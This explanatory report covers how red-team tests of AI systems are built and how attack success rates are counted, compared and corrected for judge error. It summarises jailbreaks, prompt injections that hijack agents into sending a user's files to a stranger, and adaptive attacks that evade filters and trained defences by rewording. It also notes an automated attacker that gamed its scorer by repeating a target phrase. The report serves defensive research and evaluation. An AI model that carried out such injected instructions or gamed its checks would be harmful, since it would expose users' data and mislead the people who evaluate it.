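# Red-teaming and adversarial testing of AI systems: how the tests are designed and what their pass rates establish

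## What a red-team test is and how its percentage is calculated

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with the authority of its owner or of an appointed tester, to find its failures before anyone else does. In artificial intelligence, it mostly means trying to make a model, or a product built on one, do something its developer forbids, such as writing a harmful answer or sending a user's files to a stranger. Testers often report the outcome as a percentage. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. The pass rate is 100% minus the attack success rate, and developers sometimes publish it as the percentage of boundaries maintained. Counting attempts can give a very different figure from counting goals for the same test, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which was counted.

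### From war games to language models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to work on the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for much the same purpose. Red-teaming is closely related to penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a computer system. Feffer and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), report that the two differ in that a red team models a particular adversary and maps the weak points as that adversary would see them, whereas penetration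 testers simply look for security weaknesses.

Red-teaming studies of language models began to appear in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic studied attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to break as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. The team publicly released 38,961 of the attacks. In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models over two and a half days at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House account. Later events had narrower aims. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the 2024 DEF CON event focused on how to report flaws in a single model. IMDA's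 *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an event where more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested applications for data leaks.

The meaning of the term has widened. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as organised testing for flaws and weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), added adversarial methods to the definition and counted harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws. The order is no longer in force, but the broader usage remains. People now also call almost any test of an AI system "red-teaming". CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* criticises this usage on the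 ground that red-teaming is one of several phases of testing.

### Finding failures and measuring a rate

Some red-teaming only looks for failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken it to an existence proof, because one harmful answer is enough to show that the system can produce one. Testers don't have to count failures, so they can drop attacks that fail, pursue those that partly work, and stop when they find something worth fixing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's red team, distinguishes red-teaming from safety benchmarking, which runs a common dataset through several models. Unlike a benchmark, which covers harms already defined, a red team can find new ones.

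Measuring how often a system fails requires repeated trials. Language models' answers vary by chance, so one successful attack doesn't show how likely the same prompt is to work again, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. When the Microsoft team examined an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Testers also need to decide beforehand which attacks to use, how many attempts to make, and when to stop. Otherwise, the measured rate depends on which failures they happened to pursue and when they chose to stop.

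The success rates that the press reported from DEF CON were based on submissions rather than on all messages or conversations. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, count 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives 2,702 submissions and reports that 76% of those aimed at faulty mathematics succeeded. Contestants had good reason to submit the conversations that seemed to have worked, so the 76% is probably closer to the share of claimed successes that the judges accepted than to the chance that any one attempt at faulty mathematics succeeds.

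### The parts of a test

Designing a test that yields a rate starts with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what access they have and how much they can spend. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who emails hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises incoming mail. This attacker can reach the assistant only through the victim's inbox, unlike a subscriber on a free trial, who can chat with it directly. Microsoft's scheme also covers people who mean no harm, such as a user in distress whose conversation with a chatbot goes badly.

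The threat model determines the attack goals, which are the forbidden results an attacker tries to obtain, such as one harmful answer or one unauthorised action. No list of goals contains everything a developer forbids, so the list is a sample, and Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to state the wider population of goals it represents. Goals also vary in severity. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on five attack goals against an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). The mildest was to send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient. The most severe was to send the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average success rate over the five goals was 57%, with each goal weighted equally regardless of severity.

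A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written before the system under test and without regard to it, while an adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence. An attempt is one try at one goal. The designer has to say whether an attempt means a single message or a whole conversation, how many attempts each goal gets, and whether the testers stop at the first success. These choices vary a good deal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight published attack methods against three small models, and the number of responses each method could draw from a model ranged from one to 25 per goal.

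A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether each attempt succeeded. The crudest rule searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the attempt as a success if it finds none. Model judges assess simple matters such as hate speech well, but Bullwinkel and colleagues use human specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Judges make mistakes, and these alone can make two equally safe systems appear to differ in safety.

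Aggregation turns the judge's verdicts into a percentage. For n goals with up to K responses each, Nguyen and colleagues write the common version as

attack success rate = (number of goals with at least one successful response) / n.

The attack success rate is a share of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues find the word "attack" misleading because readers naturally take the rate for a share of attacks. Since the rate counts goals, a tester can also raise it by allowing more tries per goal, without changing the attack or the system.

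A red-team pass rate does not measure how much a system's protections hinder ordinary users. A system that declines every request has a perfect pass rate, so a careful tester also counts wrongful refusals, which are harmless requests that the system blocks or declines.

### What the attacker attacks

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a system to do what its developer forbids. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that unlocks most forbidden requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to redirect the system. The software developer Willison (2024) complained that people used "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, under which prompt injection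 requires an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. The user carries out a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection, such as one hidden in an email.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different tests. For a jailbreak, the judge typically reads an answer and decides whether it gives the forbidden help. For injections, CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich, which gives an agent a legitimate task and plants an attacker's instruction in the data the agent processes during that task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task, regardless of what it writes to the user. A low jailbreak rate is therefore no evidence of a low injection rate.

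It matters just as much whether the testers attack a bare model or the deployed system. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse or adding filters and monitoring around it. Filters can block an attack that works on the bare model, but tools and connected data give an attacker routes that the model alone does not offer. Some of those routes have little to do with AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing product with an outdated software component, which a malicious video file could exploit to reach internal resources. The eight targets at DEF CON in 2023 included both bare models and full systems, so a single success rate across them would not describe any product that people could use. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' admission that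 some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra safety layers.

### One test, several percentages

Suppose a developer lists 40 boundaries, things its system must never do, and testers attack each one five times. Six of the 200 attempts succeed, so the system held in 97% of attempts. The percentage of boundaries that held against all five attacks depends on how the six successes were spread across the boundaries.

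| | Six boundaries broke once each | Two boundaries broke three times each |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that held | 194 of 200 (97%) | 194 of 200 (97%) |
| Boundaries that held through all five attempts | 34 of 40 (85%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |

In both cases, a developer could truthfully report 97%, but a reader would be wrong to interpret that as the share of boundaries maintained.

Chance also affects the figure, since another 200 attempts of the same kind might have produced three successes or ten. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. One standard version, the Wilson interval, includes every possible true rate p for which the observed 3% lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is 200. These values run from about 1.4%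 to 6.4%. The corresponding interval for "97% held" is therefore about 93.6% to 98.6% against attacks like these.

Even that range can be too narrow, because the calculation treats the 200 attempts as independent, while the five tries at each boundary share a topic and perhaps much of their wording. If each boundary either always breaks or never does, the second to fifth tries add no information, and the effective sample size is 40.

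The case in the right-hand column lies between these extremes. Two boundaries each broke in 60% of tries, and the other 38 never broke. The standard error of the average, calculated from those 40 separate rates, is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 200 independent attempts. The variance is therefore three times as large, so the 200 attempts carry about as much information as 66 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.8% to 10%. The same calculation barely changes the interval for the left-hand column. The correction matters because nearly everyone who quotes the figure wants it to hold for boundaries beyond the 40 tested.

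### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), an attacker who makes 100 attempts (k = 100) has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts to succeed, or 100 in this case, which is often a more useful way to read the rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of practical security as raising the cost of a successful attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker stands to gain. Whether a 1% success rate is low enough therefore depends on how much each attempt costs the attacker and whether anyone notices the failed attempts.

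The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is the same for each one. Nguyen and colleagues, who also give the formula, warn that adaptive attacks and goals of unequal difficulty may not fit it. The 40-boundary test can be used to check these assumptions. With p = 3% and k = 5, the formula predicts that 14% of boundaries will break, or between five and six of the 40. Six boundaries with one break each fit this prediction well, but two boundaries with three breaks each fall short of it, which suggests that the weakness is concentrated in particular boundaries.

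Real tests depart from the formula in the same way. Over the five goals in the CAISI exercise, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the rate would have reached practically 100% within 25 attempts, but CAISI measured 80%. The single-attempt rates differed widely between goals, and 24 more attempts add little for a goal where attacks almost never succeed. Whenever goals differ in this way, putting their average into the formula overstates the rate of success within k attempts. It is safer to measure that rate directly by running k attempts at each goal.

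### When no attack succeeds

A test with no successes at all still leaves room for a positive rate. To find how much, take the largest p that would produce a clean result at least 5% of the time. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

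If all 200 attempts fail, the upper bound on the true success rate is 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, so a system with a perfect score on 200 attempts may still be one that a patient attacker will probably break. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Repetition also weakens the result. If every five tries at a boundary amount to one, the 200 attempts count as only 40, and the bound rises to about 7.5%.

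Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model. When the model gave one response to each request, a judge model found no successes. They then sampled 100 responses to each request, with the same wording and the software's default setting for randomness, and the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. The two results are consistent, because zero successes in 50 responses allows a success rate of up to about 6% per response, and a rate of 0.7% is enough to give a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 responses. Some of the successes may be spurious, since the responses included incoherent and unrelated text and the judge had more chances to err when it checked more responses. Still, one refusal per request was weak evidence that the model would keep refusing.

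All these intervals and bounds cover chance variation among attacks like the ones tested. They are calculated as if attacks were drawn at random from a population, like voters in a poll, but a real attacker does not choose at random. Someone who learns which two boundaries broke three times in five will target those, so the 3% average doesn't predict how often that attacker will succeed.

An attacker can also use attacks outside the tested set. The strongest existing attack in the CAISI exercise succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, using some of the test tasks and holding back the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments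 they weren't designed for. More runs of the old attack would have narrowed the interval around 11%, but would not have shown how often a new attack could succeed.

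## When two attack success rates can be compared

Researchers and developers use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard has helped, or that a new jailbreak beats the old ones. In a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the published rates often don't support such claims. Confidence intervals can't fix this, because the problem is what the two rates measure, not how many trials were run.

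Their analogy is a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Expecting the treatment to help other patients means using each figure to estimate the survival rate in a wider population. Statisticians call that rate the estimand. Calling the treatment superior is a further claim, since three-year survival leaves out side effects and cost. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, the comparison would not show which treatment is better, even if a bigger trial estimated both rates more precisely.

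Chouldechova and colleagues draw two conditions for comparison from this. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing, as two three-year survival rates are. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate soundly measures its estimand. In a jailbreak test, the estimand depends on what counts as success, which population of forbidden requests the tester cares about, and what the attacker may do, including how many times they may try. The tester can only approximate the first two, using a judge and a list of requests, and either can be a poor approximation.

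### 89% against 31%

The main example of incoherence comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly available model from Meta. Their method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches automatically for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

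Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates were counted differently. For GCG, the testers ran 500 search steps on each request and then generated one response with the final string. For Generation Exploitation, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392, and a separate classifier judged that one. The 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which the classifier would judge at least one of 392 responses harmful.

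If each response has a 1% chance of success, the formula for success within k attempts gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. The same attack would score 98% under the rule for Generation Exploitation and 1% under the rule for GCG.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG would also count as succeeding if any of 392 strings from its search worked. That would equalise the number of chances but not the computation used. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a count of responses leaves out the computation needed for gradient calculations and helper models. An attacker might well care more about success for a given amount of computation than for a given number of responses. Comparing attacks that way is also coherent, but the 89% and 31% figures don't measure it.

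Testers who keep every response can bring two attacks to the same number of tries afterwards. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives the exact formula. If M stored responses to a request include c successes, the chance that N of them, drawn at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. A request with four successes among 392 responses scores 1% at N = 1, 42% at N = 50 and 100% at N = 392. The formula treats the responses as separate attempts, which they are only if something varies between them, either the attack text or the behaviour of the model or its defences. Sending one fixed prompt 392 times to a model with no randomness amounts to one attempt.

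Papers can use the same metric name for different counting rules. "Attack success rate" usually means the share of requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises as k grows. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the term for the share on which all k attempts succeed, which falls as k grows. With five independent attempts that each have a 50% chance of success, the usual rule gives 97% and the stricter one gives 3%. Similarly, some papers use "top-1" for the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack unlocks, and others use it for the success rate of the single best variant across all requests.

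### Resampling the plain request

Huang and colleagues had also claimed that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, since the original study had stopped at 1.0. (Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words.) On the 13B chat model, the average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

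A higher temperature can leave the single-response success rate unchanged and still raise the success rate over 49 tries, because the same average can come from different spreads of success across requests. Suppose that at low temperature the model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. The success rate is 20% for a single response and also for 49 tries. At a higher temperature, suppose the model complies with the first 20 requests 60% of the time and with the other 80 requests 10% of the time. The single-response rate is still 20%, but over 49 tries almost every request succeeds at least once. The experiment showed this kind of shift, with the chance of success falling for many requests and rising from practically zero to slightly above it for others. On the smaller 7B chat model, the single-response rate climbed more noticeably with temperature.

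If more tries raise any attack's success rate, a jailbreak should be compared with the plain request given the same number of tries. Researchers don't always do this. Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and gave each method about 50 tries per request, but sent each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, without any jailbreak, and reached a success rate of 83%. In the original study, the best of the 17 methods scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%.

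The 83% needs some caution because the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues used a classifier built by Huang and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues also applied that classifier when they resampled 50 plain requests, at the much lower temperature of 0.8. The share of those requests with at least one success was half according to the model judge, Qwen3, 80% according to the classifier, 100% according to a search for refusal phrases, and about 42% according to one author's informal reading of the responses. If the classifier overcounted successes as much among the responses behind the 83%, the true figure is a good deal lower. Even a small error rate can have this effect. If a judge wrongly counts 3.5% of responses as successes, and its errors are independent, a model that never complies would have a success rate of 83% over 50 tries.

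Even by the informal reading, resampling gets harmful answers out of these older models, so it is a sensible baseline for new jailbreaks if the same judge scores both.

### Choosing the number of tries

Giving two attacks the same number of tries makes their success rates comparable at that number, but the ranking may change at another. Feng, Liu and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with two methods in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). One method randomly alters letters in the request, and the other uses a trained model to write suffixes that are added to the request. The random alterations had a lower success rate than the suffixes on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

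Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model, reversed when both had the same limit on responses per request. An attack that repeatedly rephrases the request had a 64% success rate with up to 25 responses, while one that wraps the request in fiction had a 32% success rate with one response. With up to five responses each, the rephrasing attack's rate fell to 16% and the fiction attack's rose to 66%. The second test also cut the rephrasing attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

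Plotting success against the number of tries would settle such disputes, but running thousands of tries per request is expensive. Feng and colleagues therefore estimate success over many tries from results over few. The obvious way to do this, putting each request's success rate over, say, 100 tries into the k-attempts formula, underestimates the risk. A request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimated rate of zero, so the formula gives it no chance of success over any number of tries.

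Feng and colleagues instead assume that the per-try success rates of all the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Some of the requests with no observed successes then have small positive rates. For large numbers of tries, the assumption leads to a simple rule:

share unbroken after N tries ≈ share unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^a,

where a is a number fitted to the data. It reflects how many requests have success rates close to zero, and a smaller a means slower growth in the number of successes. If 20% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries and a is 0.4, about 8% should remain unbroken after 1,000.

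The researchers tested the rule on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, the rule predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. For the random alterations against GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, the measured rate was 92.6%. The rule predicted 89.4% and the obvious method 77.2%.

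That is a large improvement, but the rule predicts the judge's verdict after 1,000 tries, including false alarms. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also reports that attack success does not follow a clean power law, the smooth curve that the Beta assumption produces. Some evidence therefore supports extrapolating tenfold, but extrapolating to a million tries would rely mostly on the assumed shape.

### Harmful requests that break no policy

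An attack success rate also depends on the list of requests. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without a jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were not harmful.

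Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many of the second kind. One request in the adult-content category, for example, asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, which prohibited, among other things, campaign materials targeted at specific demographics. One request clearly asked for something the policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless.

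Many of the borderline requests ask whether the model *can* do something, and a model that answers "yes, tell me more about your campaign" has not produced any campaign material. Some of the requests don't mention politics. The one clear violation asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Chu and colleagues published Llama 3's answers as examples, and Llama 3 refused that request. Yet this category produced their finding that jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban on political activities.

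Even when every model is tested on the same list, any harmless requests on it distort the comparison. A model that helps with them scores as less safe than one that refuses them, and a developer can improve a model's score by making it wrongly refuse. The 83% from resampling came from the same 160 requests, so some of those successes were presumably answers that nobody would want the model to withhold.

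Comparisons between categories are weaker still. A model may fail more often on adult content than on crime because it is more vulnerable there, or because the list happens to contain easier requests on that topic. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. Comparing the categories would make sense if both sets of requests came from real use of a deployed system, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of failure occurs in practice.

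### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge can err in two directions, by missing real successes and by passing failed attempts. Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. When each request gets one response, the rate that the tester can expect to report is

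expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

The first term covers real successes that the judge recognised, and the second covers false alarms. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable (α is 50% for both) and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the reported attack success rates are 46% and 60%. This table shows the error rates those figures imply, using 1,000 responses from each system.

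| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 380 (TPR 76%) | 450 (TPR 90%) |
| Failed attempts that the judge counts | 80 (FPR 16%) | 150 (FPR 30%) |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |

The judge makes 200 errors on each system, but most of its errors on System A are missed successes, while most on System B are false alarms. A reader would conclude that System B is less safe, and a published judge accuracy of 80% for both systems would make the reader more confident in that conclusion.

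Chouldechova and colleagues give reasons to expect this in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noticed that both of their judges often mistook a type of safe response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, and that such mistakes were rare on other models. In the same work, which of two other models appeared safer depended on the judge. A rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model judge put it at 64% and 36%.

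Judges' errors can also differ between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answer back. Across three models, the search for refusal phrases counted 96% of attempts as successes, while the Qwen3 judge counted 2.7%. Either judge could be wrong, but the responses explain much of the gap. Of the 50 final responses from Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request into English. The classifier from Huang and colleagues counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those were only translations of the request.

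A judge's false positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes but also wrongly flags 5% of failures. The expected reported success rate is then about 5.9%, and roughly five of every six reported successes are false. Two well-defended systems can therefore differ in their reported rates mainly because the judge errs more often on one of them.

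### Correcting for the judge

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for α gives a corrected estimate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a sample of human-labelled responses and giving a confidence interval with the result. In the example above, the correction gives the correct rate of 50% for both systems.

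The correction works only if the tester measures the judge's error rates separately for each system. Labelling is expensive, so a tester may be tempted to label responses from one system and reuse its error rates for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) allows this only on the assumption that the judge has the same error rates on each model, which is false here. Correcting System B's attack success rate with System A's error rates gives 73% and widens the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

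The correction also needs a reasonably good judge. At minimum, the judge's true positive rate must exceed its false positive rate (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). When the two rates are close, the correction divides by a number near zero, which magnifies small errors in the reported rate.

It is doubtful that real judges are accurate enough for this correction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four automated judges against 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance on average. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. On a balanced set, 58% accuracy means that the true positive rate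 exceeds the false positive rate by only 16 points, so each one-point error in the reported rate becomes an error of about six points after correction. At 45%, the judge does worse than guessing, and the correction cannot produce a useful estimate.

These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy across a whole test. People labelled only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with it on just 22% of them. The sample therefore omits the plain refusals that a judge would usually get right, and it cannot show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. But only flagged responses count towards a success rate. An attack with thousands of tries needs just one flagged response per request to count as successful, so its success rate includes false alarms as well as real successes.

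In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate made up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request. Its rate became the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction is rough because it ignores missed successes and treats each broken request as if it had only one flagged response. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more automated judges is less useful, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

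Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to report the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack. They also want testers to define the quantity they are estimating before running any tests, and to check that complying with each listed request would count as a failure. Much of this is impossible to reconstruct later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined their success rates ambiguously and that the published code often left out the calculation.

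They limit their criticism to red-teaming that produces rates for comparison. When red-teaming is used only to show that a model can fail, a single harmful answer among the 392 would still be a failure for the developer to fix.

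## Twelve defences retested by attackers who adapted

Developers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections have mostly tested them on already published attacks, and many reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve such defences with attackers who adapted their method to how each defence responded. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper's authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other organisations.

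### Why static tests overstate protection

A static test tries a prepared text against each goal, so it measures

static rate = share of goals for which the prepared text works.

An adaptive test measures a different quantity:

adaptive rate = share of goals for which the attacker finds at least one working text within the budget.

A defence can bring the first rate to zero and leave the second near 100%. Many filters, for instance, are small classifiers trained on known injections, so they learn what those injections look like. An attacker who sees the filter reject one wording can try another that reads like routine office business. The attacker needs only one wording to get through, and language allows so many that a filter which stops 99% of them still misses plenty.

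The two rates also differ in the number of tries. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the static attack was a single template, while the automated search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. Part of any jump from the static rate to the adaptive one therefore comes from the extra tries. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the same objection to comparing one try with 392.

This problem largely does not affect the rise from 11% to 81% in the agent-hijacking test that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published in January 2025. Nobody had tuned the new attacks to the held-back tasks, so the rise mostly reflects better knowledge of the model. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had looked strong until then. It was among the most resistant in AgentDojo's own results, and it withstood the older attacks much better than its previous version did. A developer who ran only the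 static test would have seen the improvement but not the weakness to new attacks.

### The precedent in image classification

Researchers who defended image classifiers had already faced this problem. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find one by computing the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards an error, and then altering the image in many small steps in that direction.

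Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to hold even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a processing step that has no gradient or by altering the image at random. Standard attacks then failed to find adversarial examples, although the examples still existed. The researchers replaced the step that had no gradient with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient, and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, within the limits on the attacker specified for each defence.

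With one of the other two defences, the classifier still labelled 47% of images correctly under adaptive attack. The defence's developers had trained it on adversarial examples that they kept regenerating throughout training.

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 recent defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Developers had often tested their defence with an adaptive attack designed for a different one, without modifying it. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each must be tailored to its target. They said some versions of the defensive techniques might still help, but criticised the developers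 for not trying hard enough to break their own defences.

### Four kinds of defence and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues chose defences that work in four ways. Prompting defences add text around the model's input. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt optimised against jailbreaks. A second group (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) trains the model on examples of attacks. Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate models that inspect the main model's inputs or outputs.

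The remaining two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign that the text contains instructions. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the untrusted text.

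The study covers three levels of access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Some black-box attackers can send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, while the most restricted see only the finished text. At every level, the researchers assumed the attacker had ample computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. In their view, a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

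All the attacks repeatedly propose candidates, score them and use the promising ones to propose better ones. The gradient attack uses gradients to choose which words to change. The team found this unreliable for text and used it only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model attacks the defended system in sessions of five rounds, and training makes it use successful approaches more often. The team gave this model the methods section of each defence's paper, so it did much of the tailoring that still needed a person in 2020. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier candidates and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The fourth kind of attack came from people the team recruited through an online contest.

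The researchers tested each defence against only the one or two attacks they expected to work best. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers learn to exploit the scoring. One automated attacker raised its score against StruQ just by repeating the target phrase many times.

### Results for each kind of defence

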